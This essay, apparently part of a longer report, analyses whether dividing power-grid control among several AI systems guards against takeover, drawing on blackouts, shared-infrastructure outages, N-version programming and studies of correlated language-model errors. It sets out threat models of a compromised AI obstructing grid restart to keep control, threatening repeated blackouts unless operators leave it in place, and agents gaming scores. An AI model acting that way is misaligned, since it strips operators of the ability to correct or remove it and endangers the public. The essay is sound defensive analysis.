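Blacking out a grid does not amount to taking control of it. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, but the last customers had power again after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped to restore it, according to *Expert Panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* from ACER, the EU's energy regulator. The neighbouring grids were able to help because their separation from the failing grid had protected them.

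Nobody was working against that recovery. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia. An attacker who wanted lasting control would have to stop engineers from disconnecting the compromised system, running equipment by hand or restarting the grid. That takes different abilities from causing an outage, and an attacker might still lack them after gaining a much larger share of the grid. For example, an attacker who held nine tenths of the generators would lose control of all of them if staff could still cut off the AI system's access.

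An attacker who controls none of the grid can still cause an outage that lasts for days. The Insider reports that arsonists damaged cables in Berlin in January 2026, cutting off power to 45,400 households and 2,200 commercial customers, and that full service took four days to return. Braun says the duration depends on how quickly people can repair or bypass what has failed, which takes spare equipment, secure communications and restoration procedures that staff have practised. Damage to parts that are slow to replace, or that the grid needs in order to restart, is therefore far more serious than their share of capacity would suggest.

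The owners of a partitioned grid should therefore protect the means of restarting it more carefully than any single power station. These include black-start generators, which can start without outside power, the communications that crews use, and the authority to grant and revoke access. An AI system that could both cause an outage and obstruct the restart might gain lasting control of the grid while holding only a small share of it. If people hold the means of restarting, the same system can probably cause only disruption.

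Manual operation works much better for recovery than for stopping a cascade. Spanish operators switch devices by hand to lower the voltage. They had connected about 58% of the capacity of these devices, but ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the rest in time. People cannot intervene in a cascade that takes seconds, but a restart takes hours, long enough for crews to work by telephone and by hand if they still know how.

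People also need reliable information. FirstEnergy's alarm system failed on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. According to its control centre's logs, one desk knew this at 14:14 but another learned of it only at 15:45, although the Task Force cautions that staff may have written these entries later. The utility's engineers had most of an hour to prevent the cascade and didn't use it. Human supervision of AI systems would be similarly weak if the supervisors got all their information about the grid from those systems.

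Disruption could still give an attacker influence. A compromised system might threaten repeated blackouts unless its operators left it in place, and a government might give in, at least for a while. The threat works only if the operators can't remove the system quickly, so it also depends on who controls access and recovery.

### What separate systems share underneath

Even when control is divided well, all the parts may depend on the same underlying layers. AI systems from different developers may run in the same cloud, reach their equipment through the same network provider, or run the same security product on their servers. If the shared layer fails, the systems fail together, however different their models are.

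On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and stopped it 78 minutes later, according to TechFinitive. It affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), but the outage disrupted airlines, police departments, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*).

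*Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024) reports that Microsoft attributed the scale of the harm to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run. The failure hit a small share of machines but had large effects, much like the loss of a few important lines on a grid. Recovery was slow because staff had to repair affected machines manually, and some users needed as many as 15 reboots (TechRepublic, *CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike had sent out the faulty update in little over an hour, without needing anyone at the affected sites.

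An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 disrupted competing AI services at the same time. Cloudflare's network delivers and protects about 20% of the world's websites. The affected services included OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video service Sora, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly had problems too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). w.media's *Cloudflare outage affects global internet services* (2025) also lists both chatbots, citing the outage tracker Downdetector. The same failure blocked the website of NJ Transit, New Jersey's public transport operator, as Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) reports.

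The fault was in the network between the users and these services, so the models may have been running normally. The distinction matters little for a grid, because a controller that can't reach its equipment has the same effect as one that has stopped working. If three of the seven voting systems on the example grid depended on one such provider, its failure would leave only four able to vote, too few for a quorum of five.

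*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the company's own account, traces the outage to a minor cause, a change to database permissions that doubled the size of a file that helps to identify automated traffic. Cloudflare's systems then copied the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a size limit in the software that routes traffic. The newer of the two versions of that software in use returned errors. The older one kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. Having two versions did not help much because both took in the same bad file.

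The outage also made recovery harder. Most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't log in, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Many people also couldn't log in to their own organisations' applications where Cloudflare checked their identity. The outage was accidental, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after it began. But if AI systems controlled the grid through the same provider that engineers used to reach those systems, one failure could stop the AI systems from controlling the grid and the engineers from overriding them.

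Both companies made honest mistakes and worked to undo them. An attacker who controlled a shared layer would not try to undo the damage, and might be able to do more than switch systems off. A security product that can crash the computers it protects has deep access to them, so whoever controls its updates could interfere with every AI system running on them. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by making two services bypass the failing software, more than an hour before they fixed the fault itself. A grid's owners would need their own bypass that doesn't run through the shared provider.

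## Do separately built systems fail independently?

A grid's owners could give each AI system its own cloud, network provider and security software, and the systems could still fail together, because developers who solve the same problem separately tend to make some of the same mistakes. Since the 1980s, software engineers have found, mostly in studies of ordinary programs, that separately written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Voting among such programs still helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent.

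### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and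 Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from opposite sides of the country also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, though chance would predict less than one shared failure.

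Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

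Voting still improved reliability. In a table Knight and Leveson published later, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, roughly an eighteenfold improvement. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) cites a factor of 20 to 50 from another analysis of the same programs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply an improvement of more than 600-fold.

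### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, criticized the experiment for several years, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called it a small class project with casual methods and too little testing, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited UCLA's own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

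In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail together, because in their own data quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, caused failures on the same input. As far as they could find, the UCLA study never tested for independence.

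They added that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers little room to differ. Similarly, rules that make AI systems' answers easy to compare in a vote may also make the systems more alike.

Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing whenever most of its members failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They replied that a group without a usable answer has also failed. The distinction matters on a grid because systems can block an action by erring in different ways but can force one only by erring in the same way.

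The reply is convincing on the main point, partly because a later NASA study also rejected the hypothesis that separately written programs fail independently. That study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), used 20 programs from four universities, and Kelly was one of its co-authors. It is less certain how far the result extends, because students wrote the programs, those in the 1986 experiment were a few hundred lines each, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that their finding might not carry over to other applications.

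Programs written separately by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

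Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Two sound programs can outvote a very bad one, but voting doesn't help when two of the three share a mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model had written all five. The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones.

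### Why programs fail together without any contact

Eckhardt and Lee published the standard explanation in 1985. Their idea was that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)², so over all inputs it is the average of θ². That average equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

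P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be the square of the mean failure rate. When some inputs are harder than others, the variance in difficulty is added to that chance, and it can add a lot. In each row of this table, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

| How difficulty varies | Chance that two versions both fail |
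|---|---|
| Every input is equally hard | 0.01% |
| A tenth of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those | 0.1% |
| One input in a hundred defeats every version | 1% |

In the last row, a second version adds no benefit. The teams in this model never communicate, and each makes its own mistakes on any given input, so keeping developers apart doesn't solve the problem. Because a variance can't be negative, versions built by the same kind of process can do no better than fail independently.

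Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative. Suppose versions built with method A fail only on one tenth of the inputs, and versions built with method B fail only on a different tenth. A version from each method would then never fail together, which is better than independence. Owners have to choose methods that tend to fail on different inputs to get this benefit. Small differences between methods are probably not enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults from the 1986 experiment and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

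Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, tested both models on a much larger scale, using programs that people around the world had submitted to an online programming competition. They analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and 89,402 for sixty, and looked at pairs that fail only if both programs fail. Van der Meulen's thesis reports that for reliable programs, a pair failed on average about a hundred times less often than a single program. If a single program fails once in 10,000 inputs, a pair would fail about once in a million, whereas two independent programs would both fail once in a hundred million.

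Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but failures became less independent as the programs got better. Knight and Leveson had suggested that this may be because testing catches mistakes peculiar to one programmer but misses misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, thorough safety testing would make each AI system more trustworthy, but the remaining flaws would be more likely to be shared across systems.

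Mixing programming languages helped only a little, except with mistakes in counting loops. C and C++ programmers made these in many forms, but Pascal programmers made almost none, because Pascal's loop gives them fewer ways to go wrong. This is the kind of difference Littlewood and Miller had in mind, but it removes only one sort of error.

All these figures apply to random inputs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Someone who wanted to defeat eight of the 27 student programs would need only one of the two inputs on which eight failed, however rare such inputs are. Against an attacker, the worst shared weakness therefore matters more than the average rate of joint failure.

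### The arithmetic for seven systems

The same reasoning applies to whole AI systems. Suppose each of the seven systems on the example grid has a 5% chance of being compromised. By the 3f + 1 bound, the grid can tolerate two compromised systems, so we count three or more as enough for a takeover. If the compromises are independent, the chance of a takeover is the sum, for k from 3 to 7, of C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7−k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of seven. This is 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the 5% risk of relying on one system.

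Now suppose that a tenth of each system's 5% chance of going bad comes from something that compromises all seven at once, such as a flaw in training data they all used. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The common cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring, and each system has a 4.5% chance of going bad separately. The total risk is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0028, or about 0.8%. If half of the 5% comes from a common cause, the total risk is 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0005, or about 2.5%.

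Adding more systems reduces only the risk that comes from systems failing separately. The table shows the chance of takeover for larger groups, along with the fewest compromised systems that each group could not survive.

| Systems | Compromised systems needed | All risk independent | A tenth from a common cause | Half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.78% | 2.55% |
| 13 | 5 | 0.03% | 0.52% | 2.50% |
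| 31 | 11 | 0.00002% | 0.50% | 2.50% |

When the calculation includes a common cause, the risk can't fall below the chance of that cause, which is 0.5% or 2.5% here. If a tenth of each system's 5% risk comes from the common cause, owners with 13 systems face a risk of 0.52%, and adding 18 more would barely lower it. Halving the chance of the common cause instead, with each system's total risk still at 5%, would lower it to about 0.27%.

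The effective number of systems is a common way to summarise such dependence. It is the number of fully independent systems that would give the same protection as the correlated ones in use, and the usual formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of systems and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of zero means that one system's failure gives no information about another's, and a correlation of one means that they always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of the share of systems that fail. In the two common-cause examples, ρ works out at about 0.1 and 0.5, so seven systems are worth about 4.4 and 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no quantity of systems would be worth more than ten in one case or two in the other.

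The formula is exact for the variance but only a rough guide to the risk of takeover. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training methods everyone uses are unsound, and that each system then has a 50% chance of being compromised but otherwise has none. Each system's overall risk is still 5%, and the correlation is about 0.47, so the effective number is again about 1.8. But the chance that at least three of the seven are compromised is 7.7%, three times as high as in the earlier example with the same effective number. That is also higher than the 5% risk of relying on a single system, so splitting control can increase the risk even when the correlation is moderate.

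None of these inputs is easy to measure. It would take about two thousand trials to tell a takeover risk of 0.38% from one of 0.78%, and nobody can deploy a grid's AI systems that many times. Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same everyday mistakes, but models could be alike in those mistakes and still differ in whether they turn against their operators, or the reverse.

Aviation engineers have long faced the problem of showing that separately written programs fail independently. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, regulators expect flight-control software on aircraft such as the Boeing 777 to contribute to catastrophic failures so rarely that none occurs in the life of the whole fleet. Engineers usually translate this as a probability of one in a billion per hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler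 and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at failure rates this low.

### Flight computers and a rocket

Aircraft makers use dissimilar computers anyway. The Airbus A310 has two separately written programs for its wing flaps and slats, which run on different microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures. The programs only have to detect that they disagree, which is much easier than running a power grid, and a grid has no such safe default.

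The Airbus A320 splits flight control between two types of computer, which have different processors and different software. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three channels built around different processors. All the channels run the same source code, but a different compiler translates it for each processor. This design protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but a mistake in the source code would be in every channel. The good record of both aircraft doesn't show how much their dissimilar parts contributed, since the makers also tested the software intensively.

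Identical backups offer no protection against a design fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, carried two inertial reference units, which tell a rocket its position and motion, so that it had a backup if one broke. Both ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. In June 1996, less than 40 seconds after lift-off, a value linked to the rocket's sideways speed grew too large for the space the software reserved for it. The backup unit shut down, the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky write in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that redundancy protects against physical failures of single units, but not against a design fault that every unit repeats.

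Seven copies of one AI model would have the same flaws, as Ariane's two units did. Models from separate developers would be more like the student programs, sharing some flaws but not others.

### Ethereum's separately written clients

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum is probably the closest large-scale parallel to the voting grid. Many thousands of computers called validators vote on which transactions are valid. Several teams have written their own versions of the software, called clients, from a common specification, and each validator's operator chooses which to run. A block of transactions becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the money at stake have voted for it.

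That rule creates the same two thresholds as the voting theory. If a faulty client serves more than a third of the network and stops voting, the rest can't reach two thirds, so no new blocks become final. If a faulty client serves more than two thirds, it can make an invalid block final by itself. A fault in a smaller client mostly affects the people who run it.

In May 2023, a flood of valid but outdated votes overwhelmed two clients at once, Prysm and Teku, according to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, the company that develops Prysm. Prysm had to reconstruct an old state of the network to check each vote, and it ran out of computing resources. Participation fell to 40% on the first day and about 31% on the second, although Prysm served only about 33% of the network. Finality stopped for roughly 25 minutes and then for about an hour. The outdated votes were a hard input in Eckhardt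 and Lee's sense, and both teams had handled them badly without copying each other's code.

A third client, Lighthouse, kept running because it discarded the outdated votes. Prysm's developers had deliberately designed Prysm to keep them so that it could find the right chain of blocks if the network split into competing versions. They acknowledged that Lighthouse's choice was better that day, but said it would have caused trouble in a split. Littlewood and Miller recommend combining systems that perform poorly in opposite conditions, as these two clients do, and here the difference helped the network recover without an emergency fix.

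A worse failure hit Holesky, an Ethereum test network, in February 2025. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three separately written clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, all had the wrong address for one contract in their settings. They accepted an invalid block, and the supermajority of the network that ran them voted for it. Two other clients, Erigon and Reth, had the right address and rejected the block, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025).

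Correcting the address was quick, but recovery took longer. Ethereum software follows the chain with the most votes, so even repaired machines kept returning to the invalid chain. Lighthouse's developers had to add an option that let operators reject the bad block manually. A grid would have a similar problem if its compromised systems exceeded the quorum, because its normal procedure for settling disputes would favour them.

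On 4 December 2025 nearly all Prysm machines failed on the main network, again because outdated votes made them reconstruct old states. A recent change had introduced the fault, which did not appear during a month on test networks. Over 42 voting periods, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in rewards. But participation never fell below about 75%, more than the two thirds needed to make blocks final, so blocks kept becoming final and ordinary users noticed little. Prysm's developers announced a workaround within two hours, and participation was above 95% within five.

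Offchain Labs credits the variety of clients for this outcome. If Prysm had served 40% of the network instead of roughly a quarter, the same bug would have halted finality. But the network was no safer in this respect afterwards. By 12 December, Lighthouse may have been serving more than 56% of it, close to the two thirds at which a single bug could make an invalid chain final.

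## How often do today's AI models fail in the same way?

AI models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, much as separately written programs share mistakes. Two studies estimated that nine or ten different models are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model, but shared mistakes affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. Neither these measurements of mistakes nor published cheating rates show whether models would also turn against their operators on the same occasions.

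### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Helm questions have three wrong answers each, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

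This measure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it shows how similar their mistakes are but not how often both get the same question wrong.

Owners would presumably want the most accurate models for a power grid, and those tend to be the most alike. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy also raised the matching rate, though somewhat less than a shared company or architecture did. Van der Meulen and Revilla had found that the failures of ordinary programs also became less independent as the programs got better.

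On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so a buyer would probably have assumed from the vendors' names that they were separate lineages.

Accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

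similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracy, if each were right on a random set of questions and picked at random among the wrong options on the rest. Two models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or a little under 0.5. The score is zero if the models agree no more often than chance and one if they always agree. Goel and colleagues found that similarity scores among popular models rose as the models became more capable.

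Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges were more lenient towards models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' actual accuracy. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher than the small Qwen model on the multiple-choice version. A grid that separates roles would have the same weakness if its planner and checker were alike. The operators might not notice, because similar models that fail together appear to confirm each other's answers (Gradient Institute, *Scaling Sameness*, 2026).

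### How much does a different developer help?

For comparison, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested copies of a single model in a simulated market where AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten agents running on copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made errors with a correlation of 0.70. By the effective-number formula, those ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were each right between 66% and 70% of the time, and a single agent was right 70% of the time.

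The researchers then compared four small models from different developers. The table's last column gives the result of the same formula for the seven systems on the example grid.

| Agents | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Seven are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Seven different models clearly fail together less often than seven copies of one model, but still much more often than seven independent systems would. The questions may exaggerate the problem because they came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which models trained on human writing are especially likely to share.

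Forecasts of real events avoid that difficulty but raise another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.82, and each had a correlation of about 0.75 with Gemini's. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

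Those figures are much less striking than they look, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each draw random numbers between 0 and 1 for questions where half the answers turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, about the same as between Claude and Gemini. The comparison with people holds only if the earlier work on human forecasters calculated errors in the same way.

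Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, and combining their forecasts would not remove this shared bias. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and also found that many leading systems make highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4's forecasts were less correlated with the rest, so including them improved combined forecasts disproportionately.

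Even when a different developer does lower the correlation, the number of shared errors may hardly change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that would occur by coincidence, and the rest comes from the correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 means that both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate brings it down to 4.2%.

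Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so owners would learn far more by testing the models they intend to combine than by counting the families they come from.

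Some of this testing doesn't require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a well-trained, self-consistent model is most likely to be wrong.

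### When every model fails at once

The reliability of a vote depends on how often many systems fail together, which measurements on pairs can't settle. For example, three checkers might review four equally common kinds of plan. Each fails on half of all plans, and any two fail together on a quarter, as independent checkers would. All three could still fail together on a quarter of plans, or never.

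| Kind of plan | Checkers that fail in arrangement A | Checkers that fail in arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | None |
| 2 | Only the first | The first and second |
| 3 | Only the second | The first and third |
| 4 | Only the third | The second and third |

In both arrangements, the failures of any two checkers are uncorrelated. But all three fail together on a quarter of plans in A and on none in B.

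Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the joint failures of 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have faulty answer keys. Still, no voting rule could have picked the expected answer to any of the 17, because no model gave it.

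*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a panel of nine AI judges that classified about 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none. On the example grid, even a rule requiring all seven systems to agree would let unanimous mistakes like these through.

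### Which differences between models matter?

Some other kind of difference between models might help more than a difference in brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for one in the way models write. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program. Two responses share a lot of structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effect of length and choice of characters, they shuffled each response, measured it again, and kept only the differences that the shuffled versions did not predict. They separately measured how far the responses differed in meaning.

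They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks. On every benchmark, pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, with accuracy and difference in meaning held fixed. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once structure was held fixed. Two models that express different opinions may therefore still fail on the same questions.

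Tieman and Markou found a small but real practical gain from using varied models. They compared groups of five models with very different structures to equally accurate but less varied groups. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. When at least four of the five had to agree, the varied groups mostly answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered. A quorum of five out of seven lies between these two rules, so choosing varied models for it would probably prevent some bad actions but also block some good ones.

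Tieman and Markou suspect the gain was small because the 38 models offered little variety to choose from, even though they came from 20 providers. Their method needs only a model's responses, so a buyer could use it without help from the developers.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, up to twenty simulated firms each picked an AI model at random to rank job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of them. With the AI models' rankings, about 20% got none. Some of that gap may reflect unsuitable applicants, whom twenty careful, independent recruiters would also have rejected, rather than a bias the models share.

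Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, press this objection against the whole field, including Kim's study, of which Garg was also an author. They argue that "too much" agreement has no meaning until somebody decides how much agreement independent models would show. Kim and Goel's baselines allow for each model's accuracy but treat all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability that model j answers question i correctly at

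Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues show mathematically that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement. The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the excess agreement vanished because the method attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions. It came back as they added models from other companies. So if every available model had the same blind spot, this method would probably attribute the resulting mistakes to hard questions rather than to a shared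 flaw.

On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. On Hugging Face, which has more varied models, two clusters remained that seemed to group models by developer and family rather than by accuracy or best subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real.

The objection weakens claims about causes the most. More accurate models might give the same wrong answer more often because they are becoming more alike, or because the few questions they still get wrong each have one very tempting wrong answer. We can't tell from Kim's data which explanation is right.

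Shared difficulty does much less to weaken the case against relying on a vote, because in Eckhardt and Lee's theory it is what makes programs fail together. If a switching plan has a flaw that no model can detect, all five models will vote to approve it, whether they missed it because they share an ancestor or because the problem is hard. The count of 17 mathematics problems that 67 models failed to solve doesn't depend on any baseline. The reason for a shared failure matters when the owners decide what to do about it. Replacing one model with another might fix an inherited flaw, but a hard problem would need a different kind of check, such as a physical simulation of the grid.

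Comparisons between groups of models on the same questions are also fairly reliable. On questions from the same test, copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68 and different models 0.40, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement separately for each question, using the other 36 models' answers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.84 within one group of leading models after controlling for question difficulty, but this is a correlation in how far responses drift from a standard, not in whether they are wrong.

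The choice of questions limits all of these studies. A grid's AI systems would mostly face routine decisions, which they would nearly always get right, and an attacker would look for the ones they handle worst. Benchmark questions resemble neither kind of decision, so the percentages above can't be used as estimates for the grid.

### From shared mistakes to shared misconduct

As far as anyone knows, the models in these studies were trying to answer correctly. Models that share gaps in their knowledge don't necessarily share a willingness to work against their operators. The closest thing to public data on misconduct comes from tests of cheating, in which an AI agent games the scoring or crosses a boundary instead of doing its task properly.

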